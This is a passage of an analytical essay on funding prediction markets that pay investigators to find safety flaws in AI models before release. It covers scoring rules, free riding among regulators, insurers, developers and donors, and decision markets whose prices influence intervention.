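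In Siemroth (2014), *Why prediction markets work*, wealth has a similar effect in a market with no sponsor. Traders start with different amounts of money and different opinions about an event. Each can put effort into getting a more accurate signal, then bets all their money on one side. The richest traders have the most reason to investigate, because it takes the same effort however much they stake. So do traders whose opinion is close to the current price, since new evidence could change which side they bet on. Traders who are already sure expect to make the same bet whatever they find, so they don't investigate.

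Rich traders also move the price more, so a few of them can make it accurate even when most traders are guessing. In one of Siemroth's examples, the event is going to happen but traders' opinions centre on a 50% chance. The price settles at 51 cents when each trader has 0.5 units of money and at 87 cents when each has 5. Across 36 combinations of wealth, opinion and outcome, letting traders investigate reduced the price's average error by about 10 percentage points.

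Siemroth's market escapes the no-trade theorems because its traders never ask why someone is willing to take the other side of their bet. It also has so many traders that no single one affects the price, and each investigator gets a separate signal. The flaw market might have only one or two investigators, and their findings would largely overlap. Wealth also matters less when a sponsor sets b, because an investigator who can already afford to move the price all the way gains nothing from more money.

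### Investigators who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that the investigator cares only about average profit. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies a single investigator who dislikes risk and whose pay depends on the outcome. In the paper's example, a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and research gives the right answer three times in four. The contract pays 1 for a report on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. An investigator who doesn't mind risk would pay up to 0.25 for the research. A moderately risk-averse one would pay slightly more, about 0.263, but the amount eventually falls to zero as risk aversion increases further.

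A little risk aversion makes investigating more attractive in this example because the investigator is already exposed to risk. Without research, the pay depends on a coin toss, so research makes it higher and more certain. In a sponsored market, someone who hasn't investigated can stay out, so risk aversion can only make investigating less attractive.

Liu and Saona's formula for risk aversion can be used to estimate how much more the sponsor would have to offer. Someone who values a 50% chance of $20,000 at $9,000, rather than its average value of $10,000, would investigate the flaw conclusively only if b rose from $40,000 to about $52,000. This would raise the sponsor's average payment from $20,000 to $26,000. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, b must rise from $357,000 to about $1.9 million. The sponsor would then pay $109,000 on average for a $20,000 investigation and could lose $8.9 million.

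The formula probably exaggerates the second case, since it treats winnings beyond a few hundred thousand dollars as almost worthless. But most people would want an expected profit before accepting a 99% chance of losing $16,400. A firm that could spread the risk over many investigations would accept a smaller one.

### Duplicated effort and late arrivals

In Kong and Schoenebeck's result, the market pays traders only for information that the price doesn't already contain. If two people run the same conclusive investigation, whoever trades first collects the whole payment. If each is equally likely to be first, each collects $10,000 on average after spending $20,000. Doubling b would cover both their costs, but the sponsor would then pay $40,000 for one finding.

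Repeating a less reliable test adds information, though less each time. Suppose one investigator has run the test that detects 80% of flaws and has traded on the result. A second investigator then runs it again, with errors independent of the first run's. With b at $105,000, the second run is worth about $11,300. The sponsor would have to raise b to about $186,000 to pay for it.

When traders hold different pieces of information, the best time to trade depends on how the pieces fit together. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if the pieces are separate signs of the same fact, like two runs of one test, trading immediately is an equilibrium, meaning no trader gains by waiting if the others don't wait. But if the pieces are unrelated and matter only in combination, waiting until the last opportunity to trade is an equilibrium.

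For example, a model might be dangerous only if it has some harmful ability and users can get around its safeguards. Suppose each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, and one trader has learned whether the model has the ability while another has learned whether the safeguards can be bypassed. With b at $40,000, the first trader can expect to earn about $8,600 by trading before the second, or about $13,900 by trading after. The second trader has the same reason to wait, so an overseer watching this market might see nothing useful until just before it closed.

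Kong and Schoenebeck assume that traders may withhold information but won't mislead. Roughgarden gives an example in which a trader profits by misleading. Alice and Bob each see one of two coins, and a contract pays $1 if both are heads. Alice sees tails, so she knows the contract is worthless, but she moves the price to 50 cents as if she had seen heads. If Bob has seen heads and believes her, he moves it to $1. Alice then moves it to zero and makes a large profit at Bob's expense. This can't happen if each person trades only once.

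The sponsor can also pay for information that arrives too late to use. Suppose b is $40,000, nobody investigates the flaw, and trading stays open until the answer becomes public, months after the decision on release. The first trader to read the announcement collects $20,000 on average from the sponsor, as much as an investigator would have earned, but the overseer learns nothing before the decision. With the less reliable test and b at $105,000, someone who trades on the announcement after the investigator has traded can expect about $32,400, more than the investigator earned.

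Closing the market on the day of the decision would prevent this, although the contracts would still pay out later. Dudík and colleagues propose a more gradual solution for information that loses its value over time. The sponsor multiplies b and the recorded numbers of contracts by the same fraction, which leaves the price unchanged but multiplies the profit from any new finding by that fraction too. Hossain and colleagues also adjust the logarithmic rule during a market, but they base the adjustment on the evidence that traders have submitted.

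### Several traders who each know part of the answer

In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) study a market where the whole answer is already dispersed among the traders, but the price may not show it. They ask whether letting traders buy more information would help.

The traders start with the same prior and don't mind risk. They take turns announcing a value for a contract, over infinitely many rounds, and a scoring rule pays them for each improvement on the previous announcement. Before each announcement, a trader can secretly buy a signal, and better signals cost more.

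The price can get stuck even when the traders' combined information reveals the exact payment. In one example, a contract pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Trader 1 knows only whether the payment is in {0, 2} or {1, 3}, and Trader 2 knows only whether it is in {0, 3} or {1, 2}. In every case, each trader's expected payment is 1.5. Both announce 1.5, neither learns anything from the other, and the price stays there, although both know the contract never pays that amount.

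Now suppose the payment is 0, and Trader 1 buys a signal that always appears when the payment is 0 and half the time otherwise. Trader 1 sees the signal and lowers the estimate to 1.2. Trader 2 knows the payment is either 0 or 3. If it were 3, Trader 1 would still have announced 1.5, so it must be 0. Trader 2 announces 0 and takes the remaining profit without paying for a signal.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that the price always reaches the true value, in every equilibrium, if there is no belief at which traders get stuck like this and nobody finds it worth buying a signal. Otherwise there is at least one starting belief and one equilibrium in which the price fails. They then sort contracts by what they pay in each state:

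- **Contracts that always work.** Some reveal their value even if traders can't buy signals. Apart from contracts that pay the same in every state, these either pay one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, or pay their highest amount in one state, their lowest in another and something in between everywhere else.
- **Contracts that work when information is cheap.** If a contract pays a different amount in every state, the price reaches the true value once signals are cheap enough, whoever is trading and whatever they know.
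- **Contracts that can fail at any cost above zero.** These pay the same amount in two states, and pay more than that in two others or less in two others. For example, a contract might pay 0, 1, 0 and 1. If everyone already thinks it is almost certain to pay 1, the remaining profit is too small to justify even a very cheap signal.

The last group matters most for AI because it includes most yes-or-no contracts. A contract on whether a model scores above some threshold pays $1 for many scores and nothing for many others. By contrast, a contract on the ability-and-safeguards example would pay $1 in only one of four states, so it would always work. Paying in proportion to the test score might not solve the problem. Every score would pay a different amount, but a state in this model also describes what traders know about one another, so the same score could occur in several states and pay the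 same in each.

For contracts that work when information is cheap, the price can improve suddenly as signals get cheaper. In the four-state example, nobody buys a signal while its cost, on the paper's scale, is above 4.5. Just below that, Trader 2 starts to buy when the payment is 0 or 3. Trader 2's announcements then differ between {0, 3} and {1, 2}, which gives Trader 1 the missing information, and the price becomes exactly right. Galanis and Mikhalishchev compare this with a poll, in which both traders buy whatever signals they like, answer once at the same time, and have their answers averaged. The poll improves only gradually as signals get cheaper. Under a few further assumptions, they prove that the market does better than the poll from every uncertain starting belief if and only if the contract's price always reaches the true value.

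This is a weak poll, however, because the two traders could get the exact answer for free by telling each other what they knew. The model also assumes that traders' combined knowledge reveals the state, which rules out the flaw investigation, where nobody knows the answer until someone pays for it. In the model, a signal only has to break a deadlock, which can take very little information. The model also sets no limit on traders' money or on how many rounds they can trade. So a fall in testing costs might suddenly improve a market whose traders already hold most of the answer, but these results give no reason to expect the same when the answer has yet to be discovered.

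### Hiring an investigator instead

A sponsor who knows a competent investigator could pay that person a flat fee of $20,000 if the sponsor can check that the work has been done, for instance by looking at the test logs. The investigator takes no risk and earns as much for finding a model safe as for finding a flaw. The sponsor doesn't need to hold $64,400 in reserve, or $1.64 million for a rare flaw.

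If the sponsor can't check the work, a flat fee would reward someone who did nothing, so the pay has to depend on the outcome. If the investigator can't be charged for mistakes, the cheapest contract that makes an honest investigation worthwhile pays $100,000 for correctly reporting a flaw, $25,000 for correctly reporting that there is none, and nothing for a wrong answer. Guessing either way would earn $20,000 on average. Investigating would earn $40,000 on average and cost $20,000, leaving the investigator with the same $20,000. Liu and Saona find that the best contract has this form, with one set of payments for any report above the prior and another for any report below it.

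The sponsored market costs half as much on average, because traders stake their own money and uninformed guesses earn nothing. But the sponsor could save as much by offering the logarithmic rule privately to one investigator who can afford the stake. Hanson describes a market scoring rule with a single participant as an ordinary scoring rule. A private arrangement would also prevent duplicated effort and keep the finding confidential until the developer fixed the flaw.

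A market is more useful when the sponsor doesn't know who can find out. With b at $40,000, whoever settles the question first earns $20,000 on average. That might be a university group with spare computing time, a customer who has already seen the model fail, or an employee who knows the answer. The sponsor doesn't have to find these people or judge their credentials, and several of them can each contribute part of the answer without raising the limit on the sponsor's loss. If nobody can find anything out and trading closes before the answer becomes public, the sponsor pays little or nothing, whereas hiring the wrong investigator would waste $20,000. The drawback is that someone who could settle the question for $2,000 would still collect $20,000 on average.

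Markets may also suit a sponsor with many related questions. Hanson shows that a sponsor who has paid for logarithmic markets on a set of events can let people trade on combinations of those events without increasing its maximum expected cost. A trader who knows only that a certain flaw would make an incident more likely could then bet on an incident given the flaw, without changing the price of the flaw itself. But calculating all the prices can become impractical when there are many events.

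An overseer can also require a hired investigator to report the inputs that triggered the flaw and perhaps a way to fix it. A trader only has to move the price, so an overseer who sees it rise to 99 cents may still not know what is wrong with the model.

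## Who would put up the money

With b at about $40,000, a sponsored market would pay for the $20,000 investigation, and the sponsor would lose $20,000 on average. Whether anyone would accept that loss depends on how much the answer would improve their decisions, and on whether they could get it without paying.

### What the answer is worth

Suppose releasing a flawed model would do $1 million of harm, and holding back any model costs $300,000. If the model has a 20% chance of being flawed, releasing it costs $200,000 on average, so an overseer who knows nothing more should allow the release. An overseer who knew whether the model was flawed would hold it back only if it was, at an average cost of 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $200,000 − $60,000 = $140,000.

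The less reliable test, which detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models, is worth less. The overseer would hold the model back after a positive result, which would happen 24% of the time and add $72,000 to the expected cost. The test would also miss a flaw 4% of the time, which adds $40,000. The total is $112,000 instead of $200,000, so the test is worth $88,000, still more than four times its price.

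If the chance of a flaw is 1%, even a conclusive answer is worth $7,000, so it isn't worth spending $20,000 to get one. If the flaw would cause $10 million in harm, the same answer is worth $97,000. Rare flaws are therefore worth investigating only when they would do a lot of damage, and in those cases the sponsor needs $1.64 million in reserve.

Now suppose that ten overseers, perhaps some regulators and some insurers, each bear a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the cost of delay. Each would gain $14,000 from the answer, which is less than the $20,000 the market costs. None of them will sponsor it alone, although together they would gain seven times its cost. Two of them could split the cost and each come out $4,000 ahead. But the price is public, so the other eight would each gain $14,000 without paying, and everyone would rather be one of the eight, a problem economists call free riding.

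The ten beneficiaries could each promise $2,000 on condition that all of them sign, and guarantee $6,440 in case the flaw is found. Anyone who refused would then stop the market from going ahead and forgo a net gain of $12,000. This works only if the beneficiaries know who they are and each believes the others would abandon the plan if they refused.

Equal shares are also the worst case for funding. Anyone with more than a seventh of the total at stake would gain over $20,000, so they could sensibly pay the full cost even if others benefited without contributing.

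### A sponsor who keeps the whole benefit

Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, study a decision-maker who doesn't have to share the benefit of better information. Their example is a farmer choosing how much effort to put into planting. The right amount depends on rainfall. Several weather experts can pay for rainfall forecasts, and better forecasts cost more. If the farmer puts in effort x and the land's productivity is y, she earns 2xy − x², so her best choice is to set x equal to her estimate of y. Her average profit is then the amount by which the market price reduces her uncertainty about y, measured as variance, so she earns more when the price is more accurate.

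If only the experts want to trade, an ordinary market maker, who has to break even, won't open the market. The experts then have no reason to buy forecasts. The farmer therefore opens the market herself and deliberately moves the price too little in response to the experts' orders, so they profit by buying when they expect rain and selling when they don't. She loses money on these trades but gains more from better planting. Because she knows the price has moved too little, she adjusts her effort by more than the price alone would justify. The more uncertain the land's productivity, the larger the loss she will accept.

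This leaves society better off than having no market, but the experts still gather less information than would be ideal. Trading heavily moves the price against them, so they trade less and earn more than their forecasts cost. That extra profit is only a transfer from society's point of view, but the farmer has to pay it, so she buys less information than would be ideal. Even if the number of experts grows without limit, they gather only 79.4% of the ideal amount.

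The shortfall would probably be larger if the farmer's neighbours could also read the price, because she would ignore their gains when deciding how much to spend. Tetlock and Hahn suggest running the market internally, so that nobody else sees the price. They also prove that she could get the same result in a market run by someone else, by placing orders of random size. These orders attract informed traders, just as a noise trader's would. If only the farmer knows how large her orders were, she can subtract their effect from the price, while everyone else sees a less informative price. A neutral third party would have to hold her to the random order, or the market maker would have no reason to believe it was random.

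A developer could use either method. A regulator would find it harder, since it may have to justify its decision in public. Secrecy wouldn't make the answer worth more than $14,000 to any of the ten overseers, unless one of them bought it and resold it to the others. If the other nine each paid $2,000, they would cover $18,000 of the cost. A research firm sells its findings to subscribers in much the same way, without needing a market.

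### Hanson on free information

In *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, Hanson objects to calling a market a failure just because nobody trades in it. Several economists had argued that prediction markets need an interesting subject to attract noise traders. Hanson replies that without them, whoever wants the information can still pay for it, as companies do when they fund internal markets. He thinks of a prediction market as an "information prize", which costs the buyer little if nobody finds anything.

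One of the disputed cases was a market on whether weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq, where prices implied that they very probably would be. The economists concluded that there was no information for the market to draw on. Hanson replies that people in Iraq did have information, but the market offered far too little money to draw it out, so traders relied on clues that were easy to get. A reader of the post pointed out that this is a problem for sponsors, because a market with too small a subsidy still produces a price, and it can be hard to tell beforehand how large the subsidy needs to be.

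Hanson is right that an empty market is no evidence against the mechanism, because sometimes the information costs more than anyone would pay, and then not buying it is the correct result. But the ten overseers together value the answer at $140,000, and they still don't buy it when an investigator would supply it for $20,000. The market scoring rule solves the problem of how to pay an unknown investigator, but it doesn't get people to put up the money when they can read the price for free.

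### Two proposals

Empiricrafting proposes that AI developers, technology firms and donors sponsor markets, mostly on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. These markets would resolve on official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. Others would cover measures of AI capability, such as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

Contracts on employment easily pass three of the essay's four tests of a good contract, but few people have wanted to trade them so far. Contracts on a particular AI model have more trouble passing, because the essay rejects any figure that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. That rule would exclude a developer's own safety results unless a law required their publication. The essay doesn't set a budget, but it proposes experiments to find out how much sponsorship a market needs. It also says that a large company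 would have to join in or at least pay for research on the contracts.

The other proposal came from an active trader on Polymarket, who suggested raising $55,000 to improve ten AI markets there by paying liquidity rewards of $30 a day in each for six months. The trader's example of a neglected market was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, on which the exchange was then paying $5 a day. The trader argued that the best traders ignore thin markets, so more standing offers would bring them in and give them a reason to do research. The trader stood to gain from larger rewards, but offered to stay out of the sponsored markets.

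Liquidity rewards go to people who post offers and leave them standing. Polymarket scores each offer, per contract, in proportion to

((v − s) / v)²,

where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint price and v is the greatest distance that qualifies. If v is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 and an offer 2 cents away scores 0.11. The exchange checks the offers once a minute, at a random moment, and divides the day's money according to the scores. Traders who offer both to buy and to sell do better than those who offer only one, and when the price is below 10 cents or above 90 they must do both to earn anything.

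This formula doesn't depend on whether the contract pays out. An investigator who found the flaw and bought every contract on offer would receive no reward, while the traders who lost money to them would. The investigator benefits only because there are more offers to accept. But traders who post offers to earn the reward will accept average losses only up to the reward plus whatever they win from noise traders. With $5,500 in rewards and no noise traders, an investigator could expect to win at most $5,500, about a quarter of what the investigation costs. Traders can also collect rewards for months and then cancel their offers just before a test result is due, which an automated market maker wouldn't do unless the sponsor had programmed it to.

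The sponsor's risk also differs. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor pays when trading moves the price towards the truth, whereas a reward programme costs $5,500 a market even if nobody learns anything.

A payment of $30 a day would not stand out either. 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026) lists live programmes, including one paying $1,000 a day on Polymarket for a contract on a peace deal between the United States and Iran. Kalshi was paying the equivalent of $43.64 a day for a contract on the next day's high temperature in Boston.

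### Developers

A developer usually has more at stake in one of its models than any other organisation, so it might pay where ten separate overseers wouldn't. But that depends on how much of the harm it would bear. Suppose the developer bears the whole $300,000 cost of a delay but only $100,000 of the $1 million in harm. It would release the model even if it knew about the flaw, so the answer is worth nothing to it. It would pay $20,000 for the answer only if lawsuits, lost customers and other costs made it bear more than $400,000 of the harm. Stricter liability would therefore make developers more willing to sponsor a market or pay for any other kind of investigation.

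A developer that could fix a flaw cheaply would have more reason to look for it, but also more reason to look privately, because a public market would expose the flaw before it was fixed. A developer that sponsored a market would also have conflicts of interest. It could choose flattering questions, it would decide how much access outside traders had, and its own staff would be the best-informed traders.

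In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Even so, the pledges show that these developers have accepted hiring auditors as a way of buying information.

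An auditor can look at things that outside traders will never see. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may therefore hesitate to report something that costs the client $300,000. Audits and markets could work together if auditors published their findings, since market contracts need a public source to resolve them. Other traders would still have a good reason to stay away, because they would know that the auditor's staff had the answer first.

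### Governments and insurers

Governments have the broadest motive, because most of the harm from a bad release may fall on the public. Paying for things that benefit everyone is also a normal use of taxes. In *Building the truth machine*, Andy Hall of Stanford's business school describes accurate prices as a public good and names IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, as a possible funder. IARPA has paid for forecasting tournaments on national security.

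However, a regulator can spend less by ordering the developer to commission and pay for the investigation, as Illinois does with its yearly audits. A government that has already approved a model, or that wants its AI industry to grow quickly, might also dislike funding a market whose price suggests the government was wrong.

In the United States, the exchanges are also regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees event contracts. In August 2026, its staff warned exchanges to expect closer scrutiny of incentive programmes. The law firm Willkie (2026) explains that exchanges should fully describe each programme's purpose, duration, eligible traders and payments. This doesn't prevent a sponsored market on AI, but it adds paperwork to a market that might be worth only $5,500.

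Insurers that cover AI seem to have a strong interest in the answer. An insurer that covered a hundred companies using the same model could face a hundred claims from one flaw, and might easily hold more than a seventh of the total risk. But insurers can also exclude AI, which leaves them with nothing to lose from the flaw and no reason to pay for an investigation. These exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

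Insurers that do want to sell cover have a reason to keep what they learn to themselves, because it lets them set better premiums than their rivals. A public price would help the rivals just as much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally has founded DLTASKOP to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. Such a company can investigate once and charge each insurer separately, which deals with free riding better than a public market does. An insurer that sponsored a market could also have a conflict of interest, since an alarming price would help justify higher premiums.

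### Donors and exchanges

Free riding matters least to a donor who wants everyone to have the information. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a hypothetical $1 million of liquidity for each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket. With that much liquidity, the sponsor might overpay for answers. If $1 million were the maximum loss of an automated market maker that opened at 20 cents, its liquidity parameter b would be about $620,000, and whoever settled the flaw question would earn about $310,000 on average for $20,000 of work. The money would make more sense for questions that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to answer.

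The essay concludes that the plan would be worth doing if money were abundant, but that grants to selected forecasting organisations would be a more efficient way to spend $100 million. Its writer has an interest in that conclusion as a member of one such organisation, Sentinel, which forecasts catastrophes. Donors could also run paid tournaments. For a question like the one about the flaw, the simplest option is to pay an investigator $20,000 and publish the report.

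A donor may want a particular answer. The same essay warns that people can use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing forecasters who already agree with them. Real stakes make this harder because anyone can bet against a price that looks wrong, but the donor still chooses which questions to fund.

Exchanges already spend heavily on liquidity. Polymarket budgeted over $5 million in rewards for sports and esports in April 2026 alone, about 90 times the cost of the ten-market AI plan. Hall argues that exchanges should use some of their sports income to support political and policy markets, because their claim to be more than bookmakers depends on such markets. He estimates that news outlets should report prices from only 1.3% of the political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, because the rest could be manipulated too cheaply.

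Exchanges earn money from trading, whether or not the price is useful to an overseer, so a slow contract on a safety test would have to compete with football contracts for subsidies. Exchanges do fund some research. According to Fortune (2026), Polymarket's new institute will give 12 doctoral researchers $10,000 each to study subjects such as forecasting and market design. That might improve prediction markets in general, but it doesn't pay anyone to test a model.

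Exchanges may prefer to list AI contracts that attract hedgers, because these need less subsidy. Kalshi has expanded its contracts on the cost of AI computing, which Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026) describes as useful to companies with large computing bills. But an overseer can learn little from the prices of these contracts about whether a model is safe.

### Sponsorship so far

Polymarket has since opened its reward programme to outside sponsors, so either proposal could now go ahead there without special permission. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* explains that a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day pays for ten days of extra rewards and gets nothing back. The article's most obvious candidate for a sponsor is therefore someone who already has a large position in a thin market and wants more people to trade with.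 van Haaster, in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, adds that sponsors cannot withdraw their money, and reports one trader's worry that a sponsor with inside knowledge could use the rewards to attract less informed traders and profit from them. An overseer would welcome the information in those trades, but the traders who lost money might stop using the market.

No developer, insurer, government or large donor appears to have publicly sponsored a market on an AI model's safety. Small or anonymous contributions are harder to rule out, since anyone can make one. The closest thing to a sponsored AI market is a two-year partnership between Crypto.com and the business publication PYMNTS to launch contracts on AI adoption, which is different from paying people to quote prices or investigate.

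The best-documented case of sponsorship is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On 17 February 2026 someone added about $70,000 in rewards, and Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* tracks the next three days. The quantity on offer at the best prices rose 23.5-fold. A trader could have bought $100,000 worth of "yes" contracts in 4.3% of the order-book snapshots before the sponsorship and in all of them afterwards. The number of people posting offers rose from 302 to 639. Traders who first appeared on the day after the money arrived had a median profit of $7.52, compared with $30.10 for those already there, though they had had less time to make it.

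Money can create a deep market within minutes, but a deeper market may not be more accurate. Hall cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 political contracts from 2024. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, predicted 93% of outcomes correctly, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of event.

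The Jesus contract was also unusually safe for the people collecting rewards, because they could post large offers without much fear that the next buyer knew something they didn't. On a contract about a model that an auditor has just finished testing, they would worry about that constantly, so $70,000 might buy far fewer offers.

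## Theory: when acting on the price changes the outcome

So far, the flaw contract has paid $1 if the flaw exists, whatever anyone does about it. Overseers care more about harm, so suppose the contract instead pays $1 if the model causes a specified kind of harm within a year. For simplicity, assume that the flaw will cause this harm unless the developer fixes it before release, and that nothing else can cause the harm. The price again opens at 20 cents.

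An investigator finds the flaw and buys until the price reaches 90 cents. The developer notices the price, looks for the flaw and fixes it. The model then does no harm, so the investigator loses the bet. With b at $40,000, the loss is $83,200, on top of the $20,000 spent investigating.

### Better ways to use the finding

In the earlier example, releasing a flawed model did $1 million of harm and holding a model back cost $300,000, so an overseer should step in once the chance of a flaw passes 30%. If everyone knows that the overseer will do this, an investigator who has found the flaw has several options:

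| What the investigator does | What happens | Trading profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buys up to 90 cents before the release | The developer fixes the flaw | −$83,200 |
| Sells until the price is near zero, then tells the developer | The developer fixes the flaw | +$8,900 |
| Buys until the price is just under 30 cents | The model does harm | +$16,200 |
| Stays silent, then buys after the release | The model does harm | +$64,400 |

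The most profitable choice for someone who finds a flaw is to wait until it is too late to prevent the harm. Selling and then reporting the flaw prevents the harm, but it pays much less and doesn't cover the cost of the investigation. It also lowers the price just after the flaw has been found.

The overseer could treat any rise above 20 cents as a warning, but then the investigator would leave the price alone. If every trader knows about the flaw, no price can match what the contract will be worth. The overseer steps in at any price above 30 cents, which makes the contract worth nothing, and releases the model at any lower price, which makes it worth $1.

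A consistent price can exist if the overseer's chance of stepping in rises gradually with the price. For example, if that chance equalled the price, 50 cents would be correct. But the harm would happen half the time, even though every trader knew it would happen unless the overseer stepped in.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the general problem. Forecasters ordinarily assume that the outcome depends on facts about the world and on chance. If people act on a market's forecast, the outcome also depends on the price. Their reaction can make the forecast less likely to come true (self-defeating) or more likely (self-fulfilling). A contract on whether the developer will delay the release could be self-fulfilling, because a rising price might alarm the overseer into delaying it.

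Nechepurenko warns that in a thin market the price can move a long way for no good reason and still influence people who take it seriously. Even large markets have brief swings. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory jumped about 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. If the release is not too close, an overseer could wait to see whether a rise lasts.

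### What bank supervisors can learn from share prices

*Market-Based Corrective Actions*, by Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, studies the same problem in the stock market, where people such as bank supervisors use share prices to decide when to intervene. Traders anticipate the intervention, so prices may reveal less. In the harm market, a price of 10 cents might mean that the model is probably sound, or that traders are certain of the flaw but 90% sure that the overseer will catch it. An overseer with some test results of its own has a better chance of telling which. Bond and colleagues likewise find that the market's information and the decision-maker's own information are complementary, so a market is a poor replacement for an overseer's own evaluations.

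Acting on the price can also make it less informative. Bond and Goldstein (2009) show in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that traders may have less reason to trade on what they know when a government learns from the price. In a model by Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017), informed investors avoid large trades when they know conditions are bad, because an intervention would make their information less valuable. The authority therefore has to balance getting information from the market against using it.

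In the published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein conclude that governments should limit transparency in some respects. For example, an overseer might keep its 30-cent threshold secret so that investigators couldn't stop just below it. But investigators could still wait until after the release.

### Betting on the flaw instead of the harm

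Rewording the contract removes much of the problem. Suppose it pays $1 if an independent laboratory confirms by 30 June that the version of the model submitted on 1 March has the flaw. The developer can fix later versions without affecting the bet. Publicity now helps an investigator who finds the flaw, because they can buy contracts, send the laboratory the inputs that trigger it, and collect $64,400.

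This contract needs a laboratory that will run the test and a developer that will give the laboratory the old version. If traders think there is only a 50% chance of a test, a 20% chance of a flaw produces a price of 10 cents. An overseer who took that price as the chance of a flaw would underestimate it by half. The contract also has to name the flaw in advance, so it gives nobody a reason to look for other flaws.

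A bounty could cover any serious flaw that the developer can reproduce. If the chance of finding one is 20%, a $100,000 bounty would, on average, pay for a $20,000 investigation. But the bounty pays nothing for showing that a model is sound. If nobody claims it, the overseer can't tell whether investigators found nothing or never looked.

A sponsor could also offer a bounty alongside the harm contract. If the bounty were more than about $55,500, an investigator would do better by selling, reporting the flaw and claiming the bounty than by waiting for the harm.

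### Contracts that depend on release

An overseer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely the model is to do harm if released. The price of a conditional contract seems to give this probability directly. The contract pays $1 if the overseer releases the model and it does harm. If the overseer holds the model back, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money.

Investigators no longer lose their bets by giving a warning, but they don't earn anything either. If an investigator finds the flaw and pushes the price to 99 cents, the overseer holds the model back and the exchange cancels the trades, but the investigator has still spent $20,000 on the investigation. If there is no flaw, the investigator earns $8,900 from trading. The average trading profit is about $7,100, so b would have to rise from $40,000 to about $112,000 to cover the cost. An investigator who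 has found the flaw still has a reason to stop just below 30 cents, let the release go ahead and collect the $16,200.

An overseer can misread the price even when traders are honest. Suppose a developer has a private test that catches 90% of flaws and never raises a false alarm, and the developer releases only models that pass. If 20 of 100 models have the flaw, the developer releases two of them along with the 80 sound ones. Traders should price harm after release at 2 in 82, or about 2.4 cents on the dollar. An overseer who took this price as proof that the model was safe and told the developer to skip the test would face a 20% chance of harm.

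### Why honesty needs a random choice

Hanson proposed using conditional markets to choose between options, an arrangement called a decision market. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who hires whichever of two programmers, A and B, has the higher market price for finishing a project on time. The prices imply a 60% chance for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, and the exchange cancels the trades on A. The expert does better by also pushing B's price below 70%, because the manager then hires A, the worse programmer, and the correction to A's price earns a profit.

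Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader. A decision-maker can learn which option is best from a single expert, but several traders can affect one another's pay by changing the decision.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. If two traders' beliefs differ only about such an option, nobody will ever find out which of them is right, so either could report the other's belief and expect the same pay. No payment rule can then make honest reporting strictly better for both.

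The solution is to give every option some chance and adjust the payouts:

payout = ordinary payout / probability of the option taken.

The trader is paid for an option only if the overseer takes it. If the overseer takes it with probability d, the trader receives the ordinary payout divided by d. Dividing by d offsets the chance of not being paid, so the trader's average pay from that option doesn't depend on d, and the trader gains nothing by changing the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that a trader who doesn't mind risk and considers one trade at a time then does best by trading honestly. A trader who plans several trades may still gain by misleading others.

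### Releasing one suspect model in a hundred

Suppose the overseer promises that when the conditional price is above 30 cents, it will hold the model back 99% of the time and release it the other 1%. Payouts after one of these random releases are 100 times larger than usual. An investigator who finds the flaw and pushes the price almost to $1 will usually get nothing, but has a 1% chance of collecting $6.4 million. The average is $64,400, the same as in the original flaw market.

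The overseer can choose a different chance, at a price:

| Chance of releasing a suspect model | Payouts multiplied by | Sponsor's largest loss | Average harm per flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $644,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $6.4 million | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $64 million | $1,000 |

As the chance approaches zero, the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues show how a sponsor with a fixed budget can calculate the lowest chance it can afford. With a $1 million budget, the overseer would have to release suspect models about 6.4% of the time.

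Traders need money too, because they have to cover possible losses. In the 1% case, an investigator who moved the price to 99 cents would lose $17.5 million if the overseer released the model and it turned out to be sound. The exchange would have to collect that much in advance or trust the investigator to pay it later.

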